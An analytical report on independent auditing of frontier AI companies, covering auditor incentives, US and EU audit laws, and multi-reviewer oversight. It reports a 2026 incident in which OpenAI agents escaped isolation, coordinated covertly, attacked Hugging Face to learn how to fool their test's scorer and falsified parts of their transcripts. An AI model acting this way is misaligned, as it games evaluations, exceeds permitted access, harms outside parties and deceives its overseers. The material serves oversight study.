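| Cap on income from one client | Dependence on a single company | Choose a lenient auditor |
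| Pooled fund that also selects | Fees and repeat contracts | Restrict access; press the fund to be lenient |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's choice of auditor | Restrict access; offer other business |
| Licensed verifiers | None, unless the licence bans it | Choose and pay the most lenient licence holder |
| Liability insurance | The inspector's freedom from the cost of a missed fault | Look for a lenient insurer |

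**Disclosure** is the easiest to start with. Transluce will use the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, at OpenAI. It covers the minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships.

Gujarat shows the limits of disclosure. Everyone there knew that the plants paid their auditors and that the reports were unreliable, yet the auditors kept filing them. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory look, because a reader who distrusts a report still can't recover what the auditor left out. Disclosure is more useful when readers have a choice, for example when customers can choose an AI company with better-protected evaluators. A common standard also helps an evaluator refuse poor terms, since she can point to what others receive. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance, so evaluators help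 set the conditions for their own work. They therefore have a reason to ask for good access, but perhaps less reason to be strict about their own ties.

Cooling-off periods stop an evaluator from taking a job at a company soon after reviewing it, or from reviewing a company she has just left. The main difficulty is that few people understand advanced AI models well enough to audit them, and many of those people work for the developers. A two-year ban on all audit work would keep them out when evaluators most need staff. A narrower rule would let a former OpenAI engineer audit Google at once but make her wait before auditing OpenAI. She would also have to resolve the conflict of interest from any OpenAI shares she holds, because a bad report on Google could raise their value.

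**A cap on income from one client** limits how much an auditor loses if that client leaves. But a 20% cap would require an auditor to have at least five clients, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The auditor could find other clients by testing AI systems for hospitals, banks or governments. The cap should also count free computing power at its market price, or an evaluator could appear independent while relying on one company for its most expensive resource. Periodic rotation also reduces an auditor's dependence on one client, although Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports.

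Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay assessors, instead of leaving payment to the company under review. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and they want the Frontier Model Forum to help start it.

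The companies would share an interest in lenient audits, though, and could threaten to stop contributing if the fund chose strict auditors. A legal duty to pay would remove that threat, and seats for outsiders on the fund's board would reduce the companies' influence. Even a voluntary fund would protect auditors better than direct payment, because a company that wanted to punish an auditor would have to persuade its rivals to go along.

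**Assignment by a third party** stops a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends a milder form, in which someone brokers relationships between evaluators and AI companies. The practical objection is that a random draw could send a biosecurity specialist to investigate a hacking incident, and that each new auditor needs months to learn a company's systems. The assigning body could draw only from evaluators with the right skills, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. A company could still withhold information from an auditor it didn't want, so Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

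**Licensed verifiers** would be private organisations that a government approves to check AI developers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a market for this work and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under the leading proposals, so competition might reward the most lenient ones.

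Many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their licences, which supports the objection. A licence is a stronger deterrent if someone regularly checks the holder's work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body would raise q, the chance of discovery, in the condition B > R + qL. If the auditor with $800,000 of future contracts at stake faced a 20% chance of discovery instead of 10%, her expected penalty would rise to $1 million, and she would do better to report the fault.

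Liability insurance gives insurers a financial reason to inspect AI developers strictly. AI Frontiers proposes that the law require developers to carry it, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Unlike an auditor, who may keep her fee after missing a fault, an insurer may have to pay for the resulting damage. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could also charge less to companies that pass credible outside assessments.

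This works less well for the largest dangers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and the insurance pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. AI failures could also hit many customers at once, which makes them harder to insure than car crashes. Supporters can reply that insurers would still have good reason to look for smaller, more frequent faults, and that governments could require higher coverage or share the largest losses. Insurers have already asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want quick answers, because an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect for it.

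## What changes when the law requires an outside check

An AI company that invites an auditor can usually end the audit, refuse a document or keep the report to itself. Any of the four companies in METR's risk report, for example, could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it. If the law requires an audit, a company that cancels it or withholds the result risks a penalty.

In the earlier example, a clean report from an average auditor left a 9.1% chance of a serious fault, and one from the most lenient auditor left a 14.9% chance. If a company can hide half of the average auditor's bad reports, the chance of a serious fault when the public sees no bad report is also 14.9%. A duty to publish stops the company from hiding reports, but the company can still legally choose the most lenient auditor.

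Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the law should require outside checks, since the public knows about that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. This is slightly overstated for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic better, because the company discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records months later, and it could have said nothing.

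### The audit that Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm adds that the law applies wherever a developer is based, as long as people in Illinois can use its models.

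From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it, and issued the required reports with each new model. This compliance review largely does not assess whether the framework is strict enough. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including security and the internal use of models, but the company decides most of what it will do about them. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

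The company chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the act does not define. Shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a joint business like the one Accenture and Anthropic run would. The act has no cooling-off period and does not stop a company from changing auditors every year until it finds a lenient one. But the auditor must list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

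The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. The company can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. That protects trade secrets, but an auditor who has to compare thousands of logs from memory will miss things. The act lists failing to have the audit done as a punishable failure, but it doesn't list refusing the auditor a document. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary documents is not the audit the law requires, and a court would have to decide.

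Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has no stated right to challenge a redaction publicly. The state's officials also receive the redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. However, the act does not clearly entitle them to one. The reporting rate, r, may therefore be no higher for the regulator than for the public.

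The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second-lowest level of assurance costs $1 million or more, so a company that considered only the money might do as well to skip its first audit and pay the fine. Skipping the audit would also bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, which probably matter more to a company of this size.

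AI companies influenced these terms. The Daily Herald reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Lawmakers also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it is doubtful whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

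### California, New York and the European Union

California has regulated auditors without requiring AI companies to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, and the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to use one of these organizations.

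A company might still want such an audit in case someone sues it. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to get certified and to seek the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names Fathom, which Freedman runs, as the source of the bill, so he is promoting a system he helped to design.

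A second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law to register from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes its independence rules, which are broader than those in Illinois because they also cover business and employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment. Auditors may not audit work they designed, and anyone who had material responsibility for a system at the company can't audit it for 12 months after leaving.

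The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company the day after signing the report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

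| Term | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Auditors that want a state designation | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Large developers, with thresholds close to those in Illinois | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally above 10^25 operations |
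| Duty to have an outside check | Yes, every year | No | No | No | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Who selects and pays | The company | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | — | The company under the code; the European Commission for its own evaluations |
| Independence | No financial interest; no payment by result | No control by the company; no payment by result | No ties likely to impair judgment; limits on job moves | — | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
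| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No guarantee | No guarantee, but the auditor must list gaps | — | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, including source code |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Auditors' yearly reports on their methods | The report goes to the company | Safety framework and model reports, but no audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
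| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of designation | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | Audits from January 2028 | In force January 2027; designation rules due by January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

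New York requires companies to disclose how they manage risk but, unlike Illinois, does not require an outside check of the disclosure. New York's amended law and the Illinois act otherwise share much of their structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting safety measures to demonstrating that they work, similar to the yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under both laws, companies choose and pay their own auditors. But the EU law, unlike the Illinois act, bars auditors from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters for a year before and after the audit.

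The EU's AI Act goes furthest in giving officials access to evidence. The European Commission can ask for documents, examine a model through an API or its source code, and appoint its own experts. It can also fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Refusal could therefore be expensive, but the Commission has to decide to investigate first, and it has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

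The act's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could apply often.

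The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and carries no penalty. It may still have had some effect, because ITPro reported that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its four evaluators. But OpenAI settled the scope and length of the evaluators' work in contracts with them. The FRONTIER Act, which would create licensed verifiers across the United States, was still a bill in Congress when Freedman and Hadfield wrote in August 2026. If Congress passed a law with equivalent audits, Illinois could let companies comply with that law instead of its own rules.

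More state rules are likely. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls the California laws a first step towards requiring audits.

### A hiring law with a record

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use software that scores or ranks job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

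For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 13 of the required notices and 18 audits, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, since the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other information can argue that the law doesn't apply. Outsiders can't see how recruiters use the score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

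In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the New York City department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's information line, it misdirected three-quarters of their calls about hiring software. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department's detection rate, d, was about 0.06.

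Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. An employer whose audit showed a ratio of 0.6 would be publishing evidence that rejected candidates could use in a discrimination lawsuit, so it might prefer to risk the fine.

Illinois should find it easier than New York to notice a missing audit. Large AI developers must register with the state from January 2027, the state will publish the list, and there are far fewer of them than there are employers in New York. A company could still dispute how much computing power it used to train a model, which outsiders can't easily measure, but few people would believe that OpenAI or Google was too small for the law to apply. New York's experience is more worrying when it comes to judging the audits, because someone in the Illinois government has to read the reports closely enough to recognise a poor one.

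### Private auditors and public bodies

A government can do the audit itself, appoint a private auditor, or let the company choose one. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared these options across nine audit regimes, including aviation safety, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an industry's risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. Advanced AI plausibly has all these features.

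Private inspection firms can hire and expand faster than a public inspectorate, and many already employ specialists. A firm that the government appoints has more reason to be strict than one that the AI company selects, although public tendering is slow. Government inspectors depend least on the company and can hold security clearances, but a public body often builds expertise only once voters care about the subject.

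Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could review governance and security and run simpler tests of the model's answers. The government could also divide a single audit. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it. Likewise, in an AI audit, a private firm could read the logs while the regulator draws the conclusion. This would limit how much a lenient firm could affect the result, provided the regulator received the evidence and not just the firm's summary.

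The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which arrangement catches more faults. It assumes that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the industry. The estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff is rough, but it gives some idea of how many more people most governments would need.

The public institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States don't need companies' fees, and both can consult government experts on weapons. Britain started its institute in 2023 with £100 million, enough to hire researchers who could otherwise have worked for AI companies. But both institutes rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, so they lack the legal mandate that Stein and colleagues count among a public body's strengths. They can also be too slow for a company's schedule, as when the British institute could not properly test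 the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

Governments can also redirect their inspectors. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that regulation had held innovators back. Ministers who want AI investment can narrow what inspectors look for, which lowers d even if nobody suppresses a report. Neither change shows that a government altered a finding about a model. A law that fixed the inspectors' duties and budget for several years would make it harder for ministers to narrow their work.

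### Investigations and lawsuits

Courts can compel evidence that no evaluator's contract covers. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can usually demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called *discovery*. In its November 2026 suit against OpenAI, California could therefore seek the internal messages that the company's new assessors can't read. Attorneys general can also issue subpoenas during an investigation, before deciding whether to sue.

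Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman has already produced evidence of this kind, including Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's requests for delay. That evidence emerged largely by chance, because Musk was not suing to find out whether the committee was working.

California's case bears more directly on safety. If the state proves even part of its claim about 80 incidents, outsiders could compare those incidents with the ones OpenAI had disclosed and roughly estimate how much the company leaves out. But a trial can take years, the judge may seal documents that contain trade secrets, and the two sides could settle before the public sees much.

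A lawsuit comes too late to prevent the incident that caused it, but the prospect of one can make people inside a company more willing to report the next incident. The engineer who hid a fault to get a $200,000 promotion thought she had only a 10% chance of being caught. If she thought it 50% likely that a lawyer would read her messages, her expected loss would rise from $50,000 to $250,000, which is more than the promotion is worth, so she would do better to report the fault.

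AI company employees who expect a lawsuit could stop putting problems in writing. In 2023, the federal judge hearing Epic Games' antitrust case against Google found that the company had failed to preserve employees' internal chats, many of which it had set to delete automatically after a day. AI company employees may prefer to discuss problems by phone, or with a company lawyer present because the other side usually can't demand confidential legal advice. An auditor who arrives the following year would then find less in the records too.

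## Several reviewers at once

If employees stop writing problems down, a second auditor who reads the same files will probably miss the same problems as the first. Adding reviewers helps most when they can find and report faults that the existing reviewers don't.

### What a second clean report adds

In the earlier example, the insider finds and reports 45% of serious faults (0.9 × 0.5) and the outsider 47.5% (0.5 × 0.95). If the chance of a serious fault is 20% before the review, a clean report from either one lowers it to about 12%.

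Suppose both now review the same 1,000 models, 200 of which are faulty, and that their misses are independent, so neither is more likely to miss a fault the other missed than one the other caught. Both then miss the faults in about 28.9% of the faulty models (0.55 × 0.525), or 58 of them. The 800 sound models also get two clean reports, so 58 of the 858 models with two clean reports, or 6.7%, are faulty.

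If the outsider reports everything the insider would, the insider's report adds nothing. Two clean reports then leave an 11.6% chance of a fault, the same as the outsider's clean report alone. Most real cases fall between these two.

| How the two reviewers' misses are related | Faulty models with two clean reports, out of 200 | Chance of a fault after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| They never report the same fault | 15 | 1.8% |
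| Their misses are independent | 58 | 6.7% |
| A quarter of faults are hidden from both | 72 | 8.3% |
| Half of faults are hidden from both | 101 | 11.2% |
| They miss the same faults as far as possible | 105 | 11.6% |

In the two rows with hidden faults, each reviewer still reports the same share of all faults as before, and the reviewers miss visible faults independently of each other. Adding a third reviewer as good as the outsider lowers the risk from 6.7% to 3.7% if all three miss faults independently, but only from 11.2% to 11.1% if half the faults are hidden from everyone.

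More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of the two wrongly objects to one sound model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, 152 of the 800 sound models get at least one objection. The reviewers also object to 142 of the 200 faulty models, so only 48% of the models they object to are faulty. A company could reduce delays by acting only when both reviewers object. That would cut the false alarms to eight, but the company would act on only 43 of the faulty models. It would do better to investigate every objection and let someone outside the development team decide which ones are valid.

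### Common causes of missed faults

A *common cause* is a single condition that makes several reviewers miss the same fault. The most important one in AI is a company's control over access to its models. If OpenAI doesn't give any of its outside evaluators access to a model, none of them can report on it.

Evaluators also tend to come from the same small field. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the group that became METR. It began as a division of a research centre run by Paul Christiano, who has since helped to oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI. These links do not show that anyone is biased, and such people's experience is a good reason to appoint them. But people who learned the subject together may have similar worries and overlook the same dangers.

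Two nonprofits that depend on the same foundation may both neglect a question that the foundation considers unimportant. Refusing company fees does not remove this problem, and may make it worse if few donors fund such work.

Evaluators who use the same tests will all miss any danger those tests don't cover. If they also use the same AI model to read long transcripts, its mistakes may affect all their reports. A company that wants a useful second opinion should look for someone with different training, tools and sources of evidence. A security firm that reads network records may add more than a second nonprofit that reads the same transcripts as the first, even if the nonprofit is better at judging AI behaviour.

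### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can use their findings to estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20 faults. If he is equally good at finding the others, his 15 faults are about half of the total, which is therefore about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

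Together they found 25 different faults, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish are in the next catch.

With so few faults, the estimate is rough. If the lists had eight faults in common, the estimated total would be 37 or 38, with about ten still to find. If they had 12 in common, it would be 25, with two still to find.

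Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the system has another 20 faults that show up only in training records neither reviewer is allowed to open. Both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still five when the true number is 25. A milder version of this problem occurs when some faults are easier to find than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap heavily, which suggests that they have found nearly everything.

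The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers divide the system between them, because their lists will then overlap little even if they miss almost nothing. The method therefore works best when both reviewers examine the same material and write their lists before talking to each other. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same fault.

### Bank supervisors who take turns

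American banking provides evidence on what happens when two overseers share the work. From the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how state and federal supervisors treated the same banks. The schedule was fixed in advance, so the timing of federal examinations did not depend on whether a bank was in trouble.

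Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and only banks rated 1 or 2 could take part in the rotation. In the 2013 manuscript of the study, which covers 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The two differed most in their ratings of a bank's management, probably because these depend most on the examiner's judgment.

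Agarwal and colleagues found that states whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had more bank failures. A bank was also more likely to fail later if its state and federal ratings were far apart. This suggests that state examiners missed or tolerated real problems, rather than that federal examiners were just too harsh. The comparison between states is weaker evidence because states differ in other ways.

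State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

The rotation also replaced a system in which state and federal supervisors both examined the banks in every period. Supervision became significantly more lenient after the change. In the two-reviewer example, if the insider and outsider alternate, each reviewing half the models, a clean report leaves an 11.8% chance of a fault, compared with 6.7% when both review every model. A bank's next examiner may still catch what the last one missed, but an AI company may have replaced a model by the time the next reviewer arrives.

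Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the rotation can be defended as a quick check by one examiner followed by a thorough check by another. They reason that state examiners reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need a thorough check.

American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* quotes a critic who saw bias in the study because two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, whose examiners look good in the results. The article adds that the ratings are confidential, so the university researchers needed colleagues with access to them. AI evaluators face the same choice between having access and appearing independent.

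### Separate regulators and extra guards

In 1999 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a reason to divide regulation between several bodies even if one could do all of it. A regulator who knows everything about a company can offer to hide a lot in return for a bribe. If two regulators each learn a different part, each can hide less and doesn't know exactly what the other has found. In their model, this makes secret deals less attractive, so society can prevent them more cheaply.

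Like random outside audits, a second reviewer from outside the company can also deter an insider from hiding a fault, because the outsider may report it and expose her silence. This works only if the company can tell that she knew about the fault, since otherwise she can plausibly claim to have missed it. The deterrent is weaker if the outsider depends on the company for future work, because the company can then reward both of them for keeping quiet.

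The political scientist Scott Sagan made a case against simply adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on American nuclear facilities. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to add more guards. Sagan argued that this could make the facilities less secure for three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation:

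- Common-mode error means that one failure can defeat several protections at once. For example, a guard who secretly works for the attackers can help them past all the others, and each new guard adds another chance of hiring such a person.
- Social shirking means that each guard makes less effort because others are there to notice a problem.
- Overcompensation means that managers feel safer and take more risks.

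All three could happen in AI oversight. If each of five evaluators has a 2% chance of letting someone steal a model, the company faces almost a 10% chance of theft. An outside evaluator may skip a dull test because she assumes the company's safety team ran it. And a company may give a model more freedom after it passes four reviews than it would have after one.

In the two-reviewer example, if both reviewers made less effort, each would have to fall to reporting about 28% of faults before the pair was no better than the outsider alone. If the company took more risks instead, the starting risk would have to rise from 20% to about 31% to cancel the benefit of the second reviewer. Moderate shirking or overconfidence would therefore leave some benefit, as long as the reviewers' misses stayed independent.

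Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But because the simulation was built on those hypotheses, it can show only that the effects could occur, not how often they do. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance. He thought the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security.

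AI companies can discourage shirking by making each reviewer responsible for particular tests and having each submit conclusions before reading anyone else's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published its report on the July 2026 attack, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. Comparing the two is a good test of what a second reviewer adds.

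METR and Redwood sent three researchers, who describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July and gave them about 80 transcripts of the agents' work, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. They returned for two days from 5 August and two more from 15 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

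| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Main period covered | May to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Main questions | What happened, why the safeguards failed, what to change | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, with help from outside security experts | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI, and talks with its staff |
| OpenAI's response to early warnings | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
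| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The two reports emphasize different motives for the agents. OpenAI reported that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold "models, datasets, and solutions relevant to their assigned evaluation tasks". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The researchers examined 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scoring, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Both accounts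 may be partly right. The difference matters because a company that worried only about stolen answers might hide the answers and leave the scoring open to manipulation.

The outsiders also described part of the agents' prompt, which Forlini noted was missing from OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agents were told to use only one specified weakness in the test software, so they could not reasonably have thought that attacking another company was part of the task.

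Only OpenAI reported on how its staff had responded. On 27 June a security tool alerted the company to unusual activity. Responders traced it to agents using the message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing them, but the agreed scope kept Wijk and colleagues from checking whether it had disclosed them all. Two reviews therefore covered the agents' behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues did not independently review how OpenAI handled the warnings. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

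The two reports were not independent of each other. OpenAI read drafts of the outsiders' report and used their work in its own. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Nearly all their evidence came from OpenAI, so the reports may agree only because they share the same gaps.

The investigators also shared a tool with the company. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were far too long to read in six days. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying, but could not rule that out. They could have reduced this risk by having another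 company's model analyse some of the same transcripts, if OpenAI had allowed it.

### Checking whether the evidence was complete

Wijk and colleagues checked messages from the agents' board against the agents' transcripts to find out how much they were missing. On their second visit they took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

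OpenAI then gave the researchers a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to a specific action and found the likely author of six more. They also discovered from the larger set that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. They would have missed this if they had published after the second visit, as they had offered to do.

Even this check could have missed agents that helped with the attack without using the main message board. OpenAI had found most of the extra transcripts by searching for agents that used that board, and the researchers drew their sample from the same board. Wijk and colleagues looked for communication elsewhere and found some, but thought it was a small minority.

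Hugging Face was the most independent source, because OpenAI did not control its records. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. According to OpenAI, this match suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The match is stronger evidence than agreement between two reports based on OpenAI's records, because it came from the two companies' separate systems. But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems.

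### Anthropic's sabotage report and the 2025 cross-tests

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work. An internal team that tests the company's safety arguments reviewed it, and so did METR. Both broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and both criticised parts of its argument.

The internal team and METR have different employers, so their agreement is encouraging. But both started from a report Anthropic wrote. If the report had left out an awkward test, the internal reviewers might have remembered it, but METR would probably have had no reason to ask about it. Two reviews of one document are therefore better at finding weak reasoning than missing evidence. METR's embedded team, which can now search many of Anthropic's internal records, has a better chance of noticing an omission.

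When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, each used its own tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes.

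The exercise removed one shared source of error, because each company ran its own tests on the other's models. But the companies could only query each other's models, so neither could check how the other had trained them or used them internally. Anthropic also found some tendency to flatter users in nearly every model it tested, from both companies. A rival may be slow to notice such a fault if its own training produces it too and its staff have come to see it as normal.

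### Overlap or only coverage

AI companies often give each evaluator a different topic. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) asked the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what the agents had done on the companies' networks, while METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's four outside groups in the November pilots also have mostly different questions.

Dividing topics among evaluators increases coverage but gives little overlap. Suppose a system has 200 faults spread evenly over four topics, and each of four evaluators takes one topic and reports 47.5% of its faults. Together they report 95 faults, as many as a single evaluator would report at the same rate with time to cover all four topics. If two evaluators examined each topic and missed faults independently, they would report about 145 in total, but this would take twice the work.

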